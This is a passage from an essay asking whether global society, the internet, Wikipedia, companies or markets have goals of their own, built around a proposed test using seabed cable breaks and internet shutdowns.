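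The comparison isn't perfect, because recommendation systems choose much of what people see, while a telephone line doesn't choose who calls whom. But each recommendation system has an owner, and the owner's wish to sell advertising usually explains the system's choices well enough without assuming that the whole network has a goal.

It is also unclear where a global goal would come from. Bacteria swim towards glucose because their ancestors outcompeted bacteria that didn't. There is only one global society, so it can't have outcompeted others. Stewart, whom Ronfeldt quotes, concludes that people would have to build a global superorganism on purpose. Heylighen relies instead on competition among the parts, which forces each part to adapt to its suppliers and customers. This may explain why the parts become efficient, but not why they would serve the whole. A factory that saves money by polluting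 a river can be well adapted to its customers. Heylighen accepts that markets don't account for pollution and that only an outside system such as a government can correct this, but no government is outside global society.

Defenders can reply that brains and companies are full of conflict too. Heylighen, in *Collective Thinking*, notes that the brain doesn't appear to have a single controller, and a smoker who wants both to have a cigarette and to quit is still one person. This is a good answer to the objection that nobody is in charge of the internet, but the internet still lacks a procedure for settling conflicts. It can carry both sides of an argument indefinitely, whereas the smoker has to either light the cigarette or not, and a company's departments have to share one budget.

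A better reply is that a system's goal may be visible only in what the system as a whole reliably corrects. No single cell in a person has the goal of keeping the body near 37 degrees, yet sweating and shivering keep it there. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* defines goals this way, as states that a system tries to reach and maintain despite disturbances. The reply deserves to be taken seriously because an observer could test it and find it wrong.

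### A test with broken cables

Seabed cables carry nearly all data between continents. Anchors, fishing gear and earthquakes damage them roughly 150 to 200 times a year, so there are plenty of disturbances to study. The candidate goal here is to keep everyone in the world connected, with each person counting equally.

Most cable breaks cause little trouble because traffic automatically takes another route. This is weak evidence of a goal, since the equipment, like a thermostat, follows rules that engineers wrote for the purpose. Breaks that force people to choose what to do are more interesting. When a volcanic eruption cut Tonga's only international cable in January 2022, the repair took about five weeks, and satellites carried some of the traffic in the meantime. A system with the goal of keeping people connected would look for another route like this, but so would telephone companies that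 wanted their customers back and governments that wanted to help.

The test therefore needs cases in which the goal and the rival explanation predict different things:

1. Find 40 pairs of breaks in which one break affected more people and the other cost the cable owners more income. Within each pair, the distance to a repair ship and the number of spare cables should be similar.
2. Count a region as recovered when its traffic returns to 90% of the level before the break.
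3. If the network works to keep people connected, the break that affected more people should usually be the first to recover. If owners are protecting their income, it should usually be the more expensive one.
4. Decide beforehand that 27 or more wins for the larger number of people count for the goal, 13 or fewer count against it, and anything in between leaves the matter open. If both outcomes were equally likely in each pair, 27 or more wins would happen only about 2% of the time.

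For example, one break might affect 300,000 islanders who bring in $2 million a year, and another might affect 50,000 people in a financial centre who bring in $40 million. Spare cables matter because rich regions tend to have more of them and could recover faster even if nobody gave them priority.

Government shutdowns are a harder disturbance, because repair ships can't end them. If the network defends its connections, we would expect people elsewhere to find ways to restore service against the government's wishes, for instance by smuggling in satellite equipment. If normal service returns only when the government allows it, the shutdown should count as evidence against the network having this goal. At least one long shutdown would count against it. The Indian authorities cut off the internet in Kashmir in August 2019 and didn't restore full-speed mobile service until February 2021.

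The most likely result of the cable test is that income predicts recovery better than the number of people does. This would be evidence against equal connection as a goal, but not against Heylighen's own candidate, the satisfaction of demand, because demand depends on how much people can pay. Shutdowns are a better test of whether the network pursues the satisfaction of demand, since many Kashmiris would have paid for a connection. If the number of people predicts recovery better than income does, the observer should find out who organised the repairs. If one group of repair companies did, that group would be a better candidate for having the goal than the whole network.

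### Parts that may pass where the whole fails

Wikipedia's editors disagree as much as other people do, but an article can have only one current version, so they need ways to settle disputes. This makes an edition of Wikipedia a much better candidate for having a coherent set of judgments. A disturbance test is also easy to run, because there is a public record of past vandalism. If the goal is accuracy, editors and bots should remove false praise as reliably as false insults, after allowing for how hard each is to spot. If they remove only the insults, the goal would be better described as politeness.

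A company is probably the strongest candidate for a group that acts as a unit. It has a single set of accounts, its board can commit it to a contract, and a court can hold it to that contract even after every director has left. Its official position may be a compromise that no director fully shares. The main difficulty is deciding who or what belongs to it, especially when contractors do much of the work.

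A market can correct disturbances without any of this. After bird flu killed tens of millions of hens, egg prices in the United States reached a record in March 2025, then fell as supplies recovered. That fits Heylighen's description of the market as a control system, and treating the market as having the goal of satisfying paying demand may predict its behavior well. But a price isn't a position on anything, and nobody can ask the egg market to reconsider contradictory views. Governments and exchanges also write most of its rules, so the case that it modifies itself is weaker than the case for a company or an encyclopedia.
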